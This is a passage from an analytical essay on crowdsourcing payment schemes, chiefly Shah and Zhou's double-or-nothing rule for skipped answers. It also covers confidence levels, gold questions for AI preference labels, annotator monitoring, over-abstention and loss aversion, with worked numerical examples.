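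More gold questions would widen these gaps. With ten, multiplicative pay gives the guesser less than a tenth of a cent and the skipper 4.5 cents, while additive pay still gives them 40 and 60 cents. But the careful worker's average multiplicative pay also drops, to 28 cents, because the worker gets 80 cents 35 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. More gold questions therefore increase the variance of this worker's pay, although Shah and Zhou say they reduce it.

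Shah and Zhou also prove that no incentive-compatible scheme with the same threshold, maximum and number of gold questions, even one that violates the axiom, can pay less to people who guess at random, skip everything or mix the two. This follows from the lemma, because W can't be negative and so a skip must pay at least T times as much as a right answer. Somebody who skips all the gold questions must then receive at least T^G times the maximum, which is the 33.75 cents in the table.

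At a threshold of 50 percent, random guessing and skipping earn the same on average on two-option questions, 40 cents under additive pay and 10 cents under multiplicative pay. The 80-cent scheme in Shah and Zhou's instructions would therefore give workers no reason to press the button on a yes/no question when they have no idea of the answer, and a reason to answer if they lean even slightly one way. The scheme works better with four options, where random guessing earns an average of 1.25 cents and skipping everything still earns 10. To keep blind guesses out of yes/no data, the requester has to set the threshold above 50 percent, although a badly set threshold causes other problems.

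### Why skipping everything must pay something

Paying 33.75 cents for a batch of only "I'm not sure" answers seems wasteful, so Shah and Zhou consider a stronger axiom, under which anyone without a single right gold answer gets the minimum. The only case this adds to the original axiom is a worker who skips every gold question. They prove that no scheme can satisfy the stronger axiom and keep all workers honest.

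A worker whose confidence is below the threshold on every question is supposed to skip them all, which earns the minimum payment for certain. Some combination of answers must pay more than the minimum, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to answer. The worker has at least a small chance of giving those answers and can't earn less than the minimum by trying, so the best choice is to guess.

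Shah and Zhou show that, even if every worker is above the threshold on at least one question, the stronger axiom rules out honest schemes unless every question is gold, which is true of exams but not of labeling. In an exam, a modified double-or-nothing scheme could give the minimum for a blank paper or any wrong answer. A student above the threshold on some questions would answer just those, and a student below it on all of them would answer only their best one. If students also have to choose between several levels of confidence, the axiom rules out honest schemes for exams too.

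### Several levels of confidence

A single "I'm not sure" button doesn't distinguish a rater who is 76 percent sure from one who is certain. Shah and Zhou extend their scheme to several levels, such as "I don't know", "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure". In one of their tasks, workers judged whether each of 21 photographs of bridges showed the Golden Gate Bridge. The task had three gold questions, and the bonus started at 5.9 cents.

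An "absolutely sure" answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if it was right and by zero if it was wrong. A "moderately sure" answer multiplied it by 1.4 or by 0.5, and "I don't know" left it unchanged. On average, these choices multiply the bonus as follows:

| Confidence | "I don't know" | "Moderately sure" | "Absolutely sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
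| 70% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.35 |

The worker should say "I don't know" below about 56 percent, "absolutely sure" above 83 percent and "moderately sure" in between.

To design such a scheme, the requester sets two confidence thresholds for each level: one at which the level becomes better than skipping, and one at which it becomes better than the level below. For "absolutely sure" in the bridge task, these are 67 and 83 percent. The two thresholds are equal for the lowest level above a skip. For higher levels, the threshold against skipping has to be the lower of the two, or no honest scheme exists. A formula then gives the multipliers one level at a time, starting from the top, where a wrong answer always multiplies the bonus by zero.

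This is also the only scheme that makes honest reporting the worker's best strategy under a suitable version of the axiom, which requires the minimum payment only when the worker marked every attempted gold answer with the highest confidence and got them all wrong. A worker who is "moderately sure" of three wrong answers in the bridge task keeps an eighth of the starting bonus, or about 0.7 cents. This gentler treatment of mistakes seems an advantage over the single button. The rater who is 60 percent sure about warfarin can report a tentative verdict without risking the whole bonus, and the requester learns which way the rater leans. Shah and Zhou warn that more levels would add noise, because people's estimates of their own confidence are rough.

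### The assumptions behind the proofs

The proofs assume that workers know exactly how confident they are. Shah and Zhou call this an idealization and give it as one reason they ask for a few coarse confidence levels instead of a precise probability. They cite psychological research suggesting that people are more comfortable with coarse answers, and an experiment on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk in which people were more consistent when comparing pairs of items than when giving numerical ratings.

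They also simulated two-option questions, with several workers voting on each. In one set of simulations, a worker's actual accuracy varied around their confidence with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Leaving out answers below 75 percent confidence still reduced the share of questions that the majority got wrong. But confidence in this simulation was roughly as likely to be too high as too low. A worker who consistently feels 90 percent sure but is right 60 percent of the time would answer many questions that the requester wanted them to skip.

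A second assumption is that workers want the highest average pay and don't mind risk. Shah and Zhou defend this by arguing that workers' hourly earnings quickly approach the average, since a task takes a few minutes and pays a few tens of cents, and people do tens or hundreds a day. This is reasonable for people who do many tasks under the same scheme. After 100 batches like those in the guessing table, the careful worker's total would typically be within about 6 percent of its average under multiplicative pay, compared with 2 percent under additive pay. After ten batches, the multiplicative figure is still 19 percent.

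The stakes can also vary widely within a task. When Shah and Zhou asked workers to identify dog breeds in 85 images, the bonus started at 0.78 cents and doubled with each of seven gold questions, up to about a dollar. Workers were meant to answer when they were more than 50 percent confident, but a worker whose satisfaction grows with the square root of their pay would answer only above about 71 percent.

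Shah and Zhou show how to correct for risk aversion when the requester knows how the worker values money. For the square-root worker, with a threshold of 75 percent and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus would start at 14.2 cents instead of 33.75 and rise by 78 percent instead of 33 percent with each right answer. The smaller sure payment makes skipping less tempting. But workers differ, and the requester can't see how each one values money, so this correction is hard to use in practice.

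Shah and Zhou assume, without arguing for it, that a worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent. That assumption can fail badly when one doubtful rule decides many items. Suppose every verdict in a batch depends on whether a medical answer that omits the dosage counts as incorrect, and the rater is 60 percent sure that it does. At a threshold of 75 percent, the rater should skip every item. Under the multiplicative scheme in the guessing table, skipping everything earns 33.75 cents, but answering everything earns 48 cents on average (a 60 percent chance of 80 cents). Additive pay doesn't have this problem, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are related. Skipping everything would earn 60 cents, and answering everything would earn 48 on average. Requesters with unclear guidelines therefore have a good reason to prefer additive pay.

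Finally, the requester needs gold questions, which Shah and Zhou note are common on crowdsourcing platforms. But if the gold questions are all easy, this scheme, like ordinary checks, won't deter guessing on hard items.

The proofs also don't establish whether enough answers will remain once people start skipping. Shah (2017) acknowledges this trade-off between accuracy and quantity in a doctoral thesis, *Learning From People*, and judges it very favorable to skipping, based on the simulations and on experiments with crowdworkers. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) are less confident. In *Millionaire*, they object that a requester with many difficult questions may collect too few labels to train a model. They let an unsure worker open a hint and then answer, and they multiply the bonus by a smaller factor for right answers that needed a hint. For example, their hint for recognizing the Sydney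 Harbour Bridge mentions the concrete pylons at each end of the arch. This should work when the worker lacks knowledge that the requester can easily supply. It is less suitable for ambiguous items, because a worker who is still unsure after reading the hint has no way to say so.

### Choosing several answers

"I'm not sure" also discards partial knowledge. Suppose one worker thinks an animal in a photograph is a cheetah or a leopard, and another thinks it is a cheetah or a jaguar. If both answer "I'm not sure", the requester learns nothing. If both list the animals they consider possible, cheetah is the only one on both lists. *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing* (Shah, Zhou and Peres, 2015) uses this example to argue for letting workers select several options.

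Ideally, a worker would select every option with any chance of being right and no others. Shah and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can guarantee this. For a single question, the reason is that the scheme has to pay workers less if they select an option they know is wrong, because otherwise they could select everything. But including an option with a one in a million chance of being right adds so little to their expected pay that the same penalty would make it better to leave that option out.

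They get around this by assuming that beliefs are coarse, so that a worker gives each option either no chance at all or a chance above some fixed minimum. The bonus starts at its maximum and shrinks by that minimum percentage for each wrong option the worker selects on the gold questions. It drops to zero if the worker leaves out the right answer to any gold question.

Take again the task of finding the one wrong sentence in a four-sentence chatbot reply. This time the rater gives the third sentence a 60 percent chance, the second 30 percent, the fourth 10 percent and the greeting none. With one gold question, a maximum of 80 cents and a reduction of 20 percent per wrong option, the rater expects the following:

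| Sentences selected | Chance of including the error | Bonus if included | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 60% | 80¢ | 48.0¢ |
| Third and second | 90% | 64¢ | 57.6¢ |
| Third, second and fourth | 100% | 51.2¢ | 51.2¢ |
| All four | 100% | 41.0¢ | 41.0¢ |

The worker does best by selecting two sentences. The fourth has a chance below 20 percent, so the coarse-belief assumption doesn't hold, but the scheme still has a sensible effect. Shah and colleagues show that workers should add options from most to least likely, as long as each new one makes up more than the set percentage of the total probability selected. In a small test on Mechanical Turk, more than 40 percent of responses selected two or three options, so people seem willing to select more than one.

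If the requester wants annotators to select every option whose chance of being right is above a fixed threshold, say 20 percent, a simpler additive scheme works. Each selected option subtracts 0.2 points and including the right answer adds 1 point, so an option is worth selecting exactly when its chance of being right is more than 20 percent. Shah and colleagues prove that for a single gold question, this is essentially the only scheme with that property.

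### Letting workers correct themselves

A rater can also be confident and wrong because they misread "now safe" as "not safe", and an abstention button won't catch that. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won’t Do It Again*, propose a second stage in which workers see a reference answer and can change their own. The reference might come from other workers' responses, and it may be wrong. The payment has to discourage workers from answering carelessly at first and then copying the reference.

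According to reviews from ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, a worker answering a two-option question should switch to the reference only if, after seeing it, they think it is right with a probability above a threshold higher than 50 percent. In their reply to the reviewers, Shah and Zhou explain that the extra margin matters because copying is easy and people are biased towards it. However, no scheme with such a threshold can also guarantee honest first answers from workers whose initial confidence is close to 50 percent. Shah and Zhou therefore guarantee honesty only outside a band around 50 percent. Again, only one scheme satisfies a version of the no-free-lunch axiom while keeping this band as narrow as possible.

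One reviewer objected that the paper gave no evidence that the payment scheme would improve labels. Its simulations assumed that the second stage would reduce errors by various amounts, and did not model the payments. Shah and Zhou replied that their proofs show the scheme gives workers a reason to fix mistakes they notice, and that psychological studies show simple reminders help people notice them. This makes the idea plausible, but workers may also abandon right answers when the reference is wrong, so the net effect depends on how good the reference is.

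## Do crowdworkers paid this way produce better labels?

The proofs for double or nothing assume that workers know how confident they are and choose whatever pays best on average. Shah and Zhou tried the scheme on real workers in nine Mechanical Turk tasks between June and October 2013. Five tasks used multiple-choice questions, and in the other four, workers typed out number plates, blurry text or speech.

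Each task had three arms with 35 workers each, for a total of 945 worker-tasks. Everyone got a fixed payment of 2 to 5 cents and a bonus based on the gold questions. Baseline workers had no skip option and earned a set amount for each correct gold answer. Workers in the skip arm could press "I'm not sure" and earned the multiplicative bonus. Workers in the confidence arm could also mark how sure they were of each answer, and earned the version of the bonus with several confidence levels. The thresholds and top bonuses below follow from the payments in Shah and Zhou's appendix.

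| Task | Questions (gold) | Threshold in skip arm | Top bonus, baseline | Top bonus, skip arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge or not | 21 (3) | 67% | 15¢ | 20¢ |
| Breed of dog | 85 (7) | 50% | 56¢ | 100¢ |
| Heads of countries | 20 (4) | 33% | 10¢ | 20¢ |
| Continent of a flag | 126 (8) | 50% | 32¢ | 51¢ |
| Texture in an image | 24 (4) | 50% | 40¢ | 50¢ |
| Number plates | 18 (4) | 33% | 40¢ | 50¢ |
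| Film certificate, play script, audio clips | 11, 12 and 10 (2 each) | 33% | 40¢ | 50¢ |

### Errors, cost and majority votes

In the bridge task, baseline workers got 23 percent of their answers wrong, while workers who could skip questions got 7 percent of their answers wrong. Shah and Zhou paid both groups almost the same on average. According to slides about the scheme, workers answered "I don't know" to 20 percent of the questions in this task. Workers skipped 25 percent of the questions in both the dog breed task and a text transcription task. The error rate fell by 60 percent in the first and by half in the second.

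Across all nine tasks, Shah and Zhou report a much lower error rate on attempted questions in both new arms than in the baseline. Total cost was similar, and in most tasks the new arms were cheaper. Workers in the confidence arm made more errors than those in the skip arm, which fits the lower threshold for giving a "moderately sure" answer in tasks such as the bridge task.

Workers who attempt very few questions can easily have a low error rate on them, so Shah and Zhou also measured the error after combining several workers' answers. For the five multiple-choice tasks, they drew 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 workers at random, took a majority vote on each question and repeated this 1,000 times. They gave partial credit when the right answer tied with others. The skip arm had the lower error in most cases, and in many of those its error was at most half the baseline's.

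This is the most useful result in the paper, because both arms used the same number of workers and skipped answers counted against the scheme. It is also plausible. Suppose three people answer a yes/no question. One is 90 percent likely to be right, and the other two are guessing. The majority answer is right only 70 percent of the time. If the two guessers skip, the remaining answer is right 90 percent of the time.

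Majority voting makes the skip option look somewhat better than it is, though. By 2013, there were better methods for combining labels in data without skips, which gave less weight to workers who seemed to be guessing. Shah and Zhou used a simple vote because nobody had yet adapted those methods to data with skips, and they wanted to compare both groups using the same method. A requester who already weights workers by their reliability would probably gain less from a skip option than these results suggest.

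### Fewer guesses or better answers?

The bridge figures give a rough check on where the improvement came from. Baseline workers get 23 of 100 photographs wrong. Workers with the button skip 20 and get 7 percent of the other 80 wrong, or about 6. They therefore give 20 fewer answers and make about 17 fewer errors. If those 20 answers had been coin flips, skipping them would have removed only about 10 errors and left an error rate of 16 percent.

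Withheld guesses therefore explain less than half of the fall from 23 to 7 percent. Workers may have looked harder at the photographs because one mistake could cost them the whole bonus. The two groups of 35 may also have differed, or workers may have skipped trick photographs they would usually have got wrong. In the dog task, by contrast, withheld guesses could account for the whole improvement if baseline workers got about 30 percent wrong, because a blind guess among ten breeds is wrong 90 percent of the time.

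It is harder to say how much of this the money caused, because the interface and the payment changed together. No arm combined the "I'm not sure" button with ordinary pay per right answer. The instructions changed too. Workers in the skip arm were told to mark "I'm not sure" if they were unsure of any answer, and some would presumably do that without a financial incentive. The top bonus was also about a quarter higher than in the baseline in some tasks and twice as high in the task on heads of countries, which might make people try harder under any payment rule.

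A fourth arm with the button, the same instruction and ordinary pay would have helped a lot in showing how much of the skipping was due to the double-or-nothing payment. In the bridge task, a worker in that arm who pressed the button instead of guessing on a gold question would lose 2.5 cents on average. If workers still pressed it nearly as often, the payment would explain little of the skipping.

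Shah and Zhou don't describe assigning workers to the arms at random. The time between posting a task and receiving the finished work was nearly the same in each arm, which they take as evidence that different kinds of workers were not choosing different schemes. That evidence is fairly weak, since quite different groups can finish equally fast. All the workers had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with 95 percent approval, so the results may not carry over to beginners.

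Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They don't expect workers to fully understand a payment scheme after a handful of tasks worth a few dollars at most, and they doubt that moderately different payment amounts would have changed the results much. But the requester uses those amounts to set the confidence level below which workers should skip a question. If workers barely respond to the amounts, the experiments can't show that people skip below 67 percent confidence in one task and below 33 percent in another, as they should under the theory.

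They answer that the guarantee matters later, once workers have used a scheme long enough to look for ways to game it. This is reasonable, but testing it would take weeks of work under the scheme. They also report several positive comments from workers and no negative ones. One worker wrote "I am eagerly waiting for your bonus", evidently before learning whether they had earned it, since a single mistake could reduce the bonus to zero.

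### Confidence compared with accuracy

These results don't show that the workers became better calibrated. A worker who skips the hardest fifth of the questions will make fewer errors even if they are very overconfident about the rest. The confidence arm comes closer to testing calibration. In that arm, Shah and Zhou found that answers with higher stated confidence were more often right. This shows that workers can rank their own answers, which is useful, but not that they are calibrated. If "absolutely sure" answers were right 75 percent of the time and "moderately sure" ones 50 percent, the ranking would be correct, but both groups would be overconfident by the standards of the bridge task, where the payments are set so that "absolutely sure" is for confidence above 83 percent.

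Showing that the payment improved calibration would also require a comparison group with the same confidence buttons but ordinary pay, which Shah and Zhou didn't have. They did put their complete data online, so anyone can at least compare the share of right answers at each confidence level with the intended thresholds.

Sakurai, Okimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Ability Grouping of Crowd Workers via Reward Discrimination*, let workers reveal their confidence by choosing how they want to be paid. For example, a requester might offer one plan that pays 6 cents for a right answer and 4 cents for a wrong one, and another that pays 7 cents for a right answer and 1 cent for a wrong one. A worker who is 75 percent confident can expect 5.5 cents on average from either plan. A more confident worker does better with the second plan and a less confident one with the first, so the choice shows whether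 the worker's confidence is above or below 75 percent. Sakurai and colleagues tested such plans on Mechanical Turk and propose a way to design a set of plans that reaches a chosen accuracy with few workers.

They don't simply ask workers for their confidence because some workers don't report it truthfully and some are over- or underconfident. The plans directly address only the dishonesty. An overconfident worker will still pick the riskier plan, so the requester also needs to measure how often workers who choose each plan are right.

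Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *EM-Based Inference of True Labels Using Confidence Judgments*, handle miscalibration after the labels are collected. They extend the Dawid-Skene model, a standard method that estimates the right labels and each worker's accuracy together. A typical version starts from the majority vote, scores each worker against it, gives the more accurate workers greater weight, and repeats until the labels settle. Oyama and colleagues also estimate how each worker's stated confidence relates to being right. The method can then give more weight to a worker's "sure" answers if they prove much more reliable than the "unsure" ones, and can disregard the stated confidence of a worker who is "sure" about everything.

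In *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-Reported Confidence Scores*, Oyama, Baba and colleagues found that using confidence reports made the inferred labels more accurate in experiments with real crowdsourced data. They also found that some workers judge their own labels quite accurately, so a requester can benefit from confidence reports without first getting every worker calibrated. However, the method's correction for miscalibrated confidence has a weakness on hard items. Without an answer key, it has to judge workers against labels it has inferred, so a confident minority that is right when the majority is wrong can look overconfident.

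### Bonuses for preference labels

All these methods suit questions with a right answer. Preference labels, in which a rater says which of two AI replies is better, usually have no answer key, but companies still want to pay for careful work. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a base amount plus a bonus if the annotator does well enough on the gold questions.

In one version of Liu and colleagues' model, an annotator either attends to an item or flips a coin. An attentive annotator picks reply A with a probability equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 95 percent of people prefer A, an attentive annotator picks it 95 percent of the time and a coin-flipper 50 percent. If only 55 percent prefer A, telling the two annotators apart equally reliably takes more than a hundred times as many questions. This shows why the researchers want gold questions with nearly certain answers.

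To find suitable questions, they run a reward model over the pairs and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50 percent. On most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90 percent of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They suggest that experts then filter the list and keep between a few tens and a hundred questions, because annotators can exploit a small set.

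Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, which recruits people for paid online studies. Some gold questions were real pairs chosen by the reward model, and others contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they split the annotators into those who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one, and compared the groups' accuracy on ordinary items. The accuracy gap was larger when they split the annotators by their answers to the real pairs.

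The result supports the claim that real pairs are better for identifying good annotators, because choosing the better of two replies is the job itself, while obeying an instruction only shows that someone is reading. Liu and colleagues go further and suggest that real gold questions have a stronger influence on how annotators behave. To find out whether the bonus made anyone more careful, the researchers would need to compare annotators who could earn it with annotators who couldn't.

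### Why easy gold questions can't reward doubt

Following the advice to use near-certain gold questions can remove the incentive to report uncertainty honestly. In the earlier scheme with a 70 percent threshold, a rater who is 60 percent confident earns 14 cents for abstaining and an average of 12 for guessing. Suppose the rater is sure about 60 medical answers and 60 percent confident about another 40. If the requester draws ten gold questions at random, about four will come from the doubtful items, so the rater earns about 8 cents more over the batch by abstaining on those items than by guessing. If the requester uses only near-certain items as gold questions, abstaining on the doubtful ones earns the rater nothing extra.

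Even without knowing which questions are gold, a rater can infer that any item that feels doubtful is probably not one of them. This breaks an assumption behind Shah and Zhou's double-or-nothing payment rule, which requires that the gold questions be spread at random among the others from the worker's point of view.

Requesters can avoid this problem in factual tasks, because they can be certain of an answer that raters find hard. A pharmacist can settle the warfarin question, and the requester can then use it as a gold question on which an ordinary rater has good reason to abstain. Such items cost more to prepare, and a reward model used to select obvious pairs is unlikely to find them. With preference labels, the doubt often comes from real disagreement between people, which no expert can remove.

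The attention model has the same limitation. Even an attentive annotator has to choose one of the two replies, so someone who concludes that they are equally good has no way to report it. The bonus can therefore reward careful reading but not honesty about a close call.

### Checking annotators against themselves

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring preference annotators by their self-consistency instead of by comparison with an expert. They argue that expert checks work badly for preferences. A rater who prefers short answers will often disagree with an expert who likes detail, even though the rater may be perfectly consistent.

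They also compare two ways of turning the monitoring results into pay, and find that the pass/fail bonus does worse. Suppose annotators must get 80 percent of the monitored items right to earn the bonus. With 20 monitored items, someone who is right 82 percent of the time fails more than a quarter of the time, so it is worth working harder to be safe. With 2,000 items, the same person almost always passes, and anyone more accurate can ease off and still expect to pass. More monitoring therefore helps less than one would expect.

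In the model, the company's loss from being unable to observe quality directly shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a pass/fail bonus, where n is the number of monitored items. If pay instead rises linearly with average measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any contract can achieve. Going from 100 to 400 monitored items would cut the loss by a little more than half under the pass/fail bonus and by three quarters under linear pay. These results come from a model rather than from measurements of annotators, but they are a decent reason to prefer a graded bonus.

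Self-consistency is still an awkward measure because it can make honest doubt look like carelessness. A rater who finds two replies equally good may choose a different one when shown the pair again, and so score lower than a rater who always picks the longer reply without reading either.

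## What goes wrong when the reward for abstaining is set too high or too low?

A badly chosen reward for abstaining can do harm once raters have worked under the payment scheme long enough to respond to the amounts.

Suppose a two-option task pays 10 cents for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If "unsure" pays 4 cents, the threshold for answering is 40 percent confidence, and nobody has a reason to abstain because even a coin flip earns 5 cents on average. If "unsure" pays 9 cents, anyone less than 90 percent sure earns more on average by abstaining. The table shows the effect on a perfectly calibrated rater with 100 items, 20 each at 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent confidence.

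| Pay for "unsure" | Items answered | Right | Wrong | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4¢ | 100 | 75 | 25 | $7.50 |
| 6¢ | 80 | 64 | 16 | $7.60 |
| 8¢ | 40 | 36 | 4 | $8.40 |
| 9¢ | 20 | 19 | 1 | $9.10 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 4 to 6 cents removes 20 answers, 9 of them wrong, and costs the requester an extra 10 cents. Raising it from 6 to 9 cents removes another 60 answers, 45 of them right, and the requester pays $1.50 more for a quarter as many labels. This is over-abstention, where raters withhold answers that the requester could have used. A 65 percent answer is more useful when several raters vote on each item than when a single verdict goes straight into a dataset.

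Paying raters to press "unsure" can also discourage them from looking up answers. Suppose a rater has no idea of the answer but could become 80 percent sure by looking something up. Answering after the lookup would earn 8 cents on average, compared with 6 cents for pressing "unsure" without it, so a rater who values the effort at more than 2 cents does better to skip the lookup. Without the button, the rater's alternative would be to guess and earn 5 cents on average, so the lookup would be worth doing if the rater valued the effort at up to 3 cents. This reasoning relies on the usual assumption, described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), that crowdworkers maximise their pay minus the cost of their effort.

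Each extra cent paid for abstaining reduces by a cent what a rater gains from finding the right answer. The requester could raise the payments to 15 cents for a right answer and 9 for "unsure", which keeps the threshold at 60 percent and makes the lookup worth 3 cents again, but the batch then costs 50 percent more. Raters who skip the lookup are also hard to spot, because they choose "unsure" just as raters who looked and found nothing do.

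### Does the option save money?

Ding and Zhou (*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, 2016) work out when an "unsure" option reduces the cost of getting a reliable label. In their model, every item is equally hard, each worker has a fixed ability (the probability that their label is right), and the requester takes a majority vote. The requester pays the same for "unsure" as for a label, so the cost per item depends only on how many workers the requester pays.

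If the average ability is m, the gap between right and wrong votes averages 2m − 1 as a share of all votes. Chance variation in that share shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so the number of workers needed grows with 1/(2m − 1)². If only workers with an ability of at least T answer, and they make up a share h of the crowd, the gap widens to at least 2T − 1. But the requester has to pay 1/h workers for every label, so the number of workers needed then grows with 1/((2T − 1)²h).

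For a crowd with an average ability of 60 percent, this gives:

| Policy | Leading term | Full bound for 95% accuracy | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "unsure" option | 25 | 170 workers | 65 workers |
| T = 0.8, h = 0.3 | 9 | 157 workers | 22 workers |
| T = 0.95, h = 0.03 | 41 | 868 workers | 96 workers |

Judging by the leading terms, a threshold of 80 percent cuts the cost by almost two thirds, and a threshold of 95 percent makes it higher than with no option to abstain. But these terms come from upper bounds with different constants, so comparing them alone isn't safe. Under the full bounds, which guarantee 95 percent accuracy, the 80 percent threshold saves hardly anything. The last column shows the votes calculated directly, assuming that everyone who answers has an ability exactly at the threshold. These figures agree well with the leading terms, so it seems right that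 a moderate threshold can save a lot of money and an extreme one wastes money on abstentions.

Ding and Zhou recommend setting the threshold further above the average ability when workers' abilities vary more. For an average of 60 percent, their formula gives a threshold of 67 percent if the standard deviation is 10 percentage points and 74 percent if it is 20.

Paying as much for "unsure" as for a label would be a mistake in practice, because raters could earn full pay by always answering "unsure". Ding and Zhou acknowledge this danger and suggest paying 1 for a label that matches the majority, 0 for any other label, and the threshold T for "unsure". At a threshold of 80 percent, an abstention would still cost four fifths as much as a matching label, so their cost estimate remains roughly right. But paying for agreement with the majority again rewards raters for guessing what other people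 will say.

Ding and Zhou also propose a method for requesters who know little about their workers. A program gives each new worker one of several thresholds between 55 and 100 percent. A threshold T scores (2T − 1)² if the worker answers and zero if the worker abstains, and the program gradually favours the thresholds with the best average score. This score has a serious weakness because it depends on whether workers answer, not on whether they are right. If every worker claimed to be certain, the program would settle on a threshold of 100 percent and treat the crowd as perfect. Ding and Zhou tested their methods only on simulated workers, where the "unsure" option beat a plain majority vote, most clearly when abilities varied widely.

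### Raters who misjudge their confidence

The cost formula above assumes that the requester can select workers by ability, but an "unsure" button sorts them by confidence. Ding and Zhou derive another bound for a crowd that has passed a short entry test. This bound has a larger constant and replaces T with a lower effective threshold. The more loosely confidence tracks ability, the lower that threshold is. Suppose the average confidence is 75 percent and T is 80 percent. With a moderately loose link (an exponent of 0.5 in their formula), the effective threshold is 69 percent. If 30 percent of workers answer, the leading term rises from 9 to 22, and most of the saving disappears.

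The same problem can arise when individual raters misjudge their own accuracy, even if the requester has chosen the right threshold. Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents, a wrong one pays nothing, and "unsure" pays 6 cents. A rater who feels 75 percent sure but is right only 55 percent of the time will answer, earning 5.5 cents on average instead of 6 and giving the requester an answer close to a coin flip. A rater who feels 55 percent sure but would be right 75 percent of the time will abstain, giving up an average of 1.5 cents and depriving the requester of a useful answer.

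No single threshold suits both the overconfident and the underconfident rater. To make the overconfident rater abstain, the requester would have to raise it above 75 percent, but then well-calibrated people who are 70 percent sure would abstain too. The raters are also unlikely to correct themselves, because they would notice a difference of about a cent only over many items, and only if the requester told them how they did. Correcting the reports afterwards, as Oyama and colleagues do, can reduce the weight of an overconfident rater's answers but can't recover answers that an underconfident rater never gave.

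Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, argue that requesters should offer a skip option without also asking for confidence levels. In their model, coarse levels don't improve the best weighting of votes, even though workers know their own accuracy and report it honestly. This is partly because of rounding. With four levels, the top one covers 75 to 100 percent, and the requester reads it as 87.5 percent. Once almost everyone picks that level, the estimate of the crowd's average accuracy stays near 87.5 percent.

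This result is narrow because Li and Varshney's rule gives all of a worker's answers the same weight, even when the worker is surer of some than others. Oyama and colleagues took these differences in confidence into account and got better results.

### Loss aversion

A well-calibrated rater may still abstain too often because losing money feels worse than winning the same amount feels good. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (Geng, Li and Varshney, 2019) applies this idea to workers under Shah and Zhou's double-or-nothing pay.

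Suppose the threshold for answering is 60 percent confidence and the bonus is 12 cents. A right answer raises the bonus to 20 cents, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. A worker who is 70 percent sure has a 70 percent chance of gaining 8 cents and a 30 percent chance of losing 12, for an average gain of 2 cents, so the worker should answer. But Geng and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave losses about 2.25 times as much weight as gains. At that weight, losing 12 cents feels like losing 27, so the worker skips the question. This weighting alone raises the effective threshold from 60 to 77 percent.

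People also tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the model, a typical worker treats a 70 percent chance as if it were about 59 percent, and a 30 percent chance as if it were 33. Geng and colleagues combine these effects in one rule, under which a worker with confidence t answers only if

t/(1 − t) > (βT/(1 − T))^(δ/α).

β is the weight on losses (2.25), α describes the distortion of probabilities (0.69) and δ describes how people become less sensitive to money as amounts grow (0.88). With these values, a threshold of 60 percent becomes about 83 percent. Working directly from their assumptions gives 84 percent, because β should have the exponent 1/α. To make workers with these biases answer at 60 percent confidence, the requester would have to set T at about 38 percent. Workers without the biases would then answer every two-option question, however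 unsure they were.

Extra skipping can improve accuracy. Geng and colleagues simulated 30 workers with a threshold of 60 percent, and workers without biases produced the right overall classification 84.5 percent of the time. When the workers distorted probabilities, increasing their loss aversion first raised accuracy above that figure and then lowered it. This makes sense if 60 percent was somewhat too low a threshold for that crowd.

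Adjusting real payments based on this model would be unwise. The typical values describe people in other experiments, not annotators, and the calculation assumes that workers think of the current bonus as money they already have. A crowdworker who doesn't know which questions are gold never sees the bonus rise or fall, and may think of all of it as a gain. The requester would do better to run a small pilot and measure how accurate people are on the items they skip.

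### Spammers and the skip option

Some workers don't read the items at all. Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016) point out in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* that if workers are paid by the amount of work they do, greedy workers will answer every item even when they can skip.

Li and colleagues' method of combining votes is vulnerable to spammers who guess on every question. Honest workers who answer more questions are probably more able, so the method gives each worker's votes a weight of 1/μⁿ, where n is the number of questions the worker answered and μ is the average accuracy of the answers. If μ is 75 percent, someone who answers one question gets a weight of 1.3 and someone who answers three gets 2.4. A spammer who flips a coin on all three therefore gets the highest weight. The requester could discard everyone who answered every question, but that would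 also remove the best honest workers. Li and colleagues switch between keeping and discarding these workers according to the estimated share of spammers.

Under double-or-nothing pay with a threshold above 50 percent, skipping every question pays better than guessing, which keeps random answers out of the data. Loss aversion makes skipping even more attractive. Geng and colleagues' main theorem implies that someone with typical loss aversion who answers by coin flip should answer only if the threshold is below about 31 percent. (One of their corollaries states the inequality backwards.) Spammers who answer everything at a sensible threshold therefore probably don't understand the payment rule or don't care about it.

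*Optimal Crowdsourced Classification with a Reject Option in the Presence of Spammers* (Li and Varshney, 2017) limits the damage these spammers do by giving less weight to workers who answer everything. The size of the reduction depends on how many of them are likely to be spammers, which the requester can estimate from how often workers skip. Suppose a task has three ordinary questions and three gold ones, and honest workers skip half of all questions. Only one honest worker in 64 would answer all six, so if 8 workers out of 50 did, most of the 8 would probably be spammers. With 36 honest workers, seven spammers of this kind and an average accuracy of 75 percent, someone who answers all three ordinary questions gets 1.2 times the weight of someone who answers one, compared with 1.8 times without the correction.

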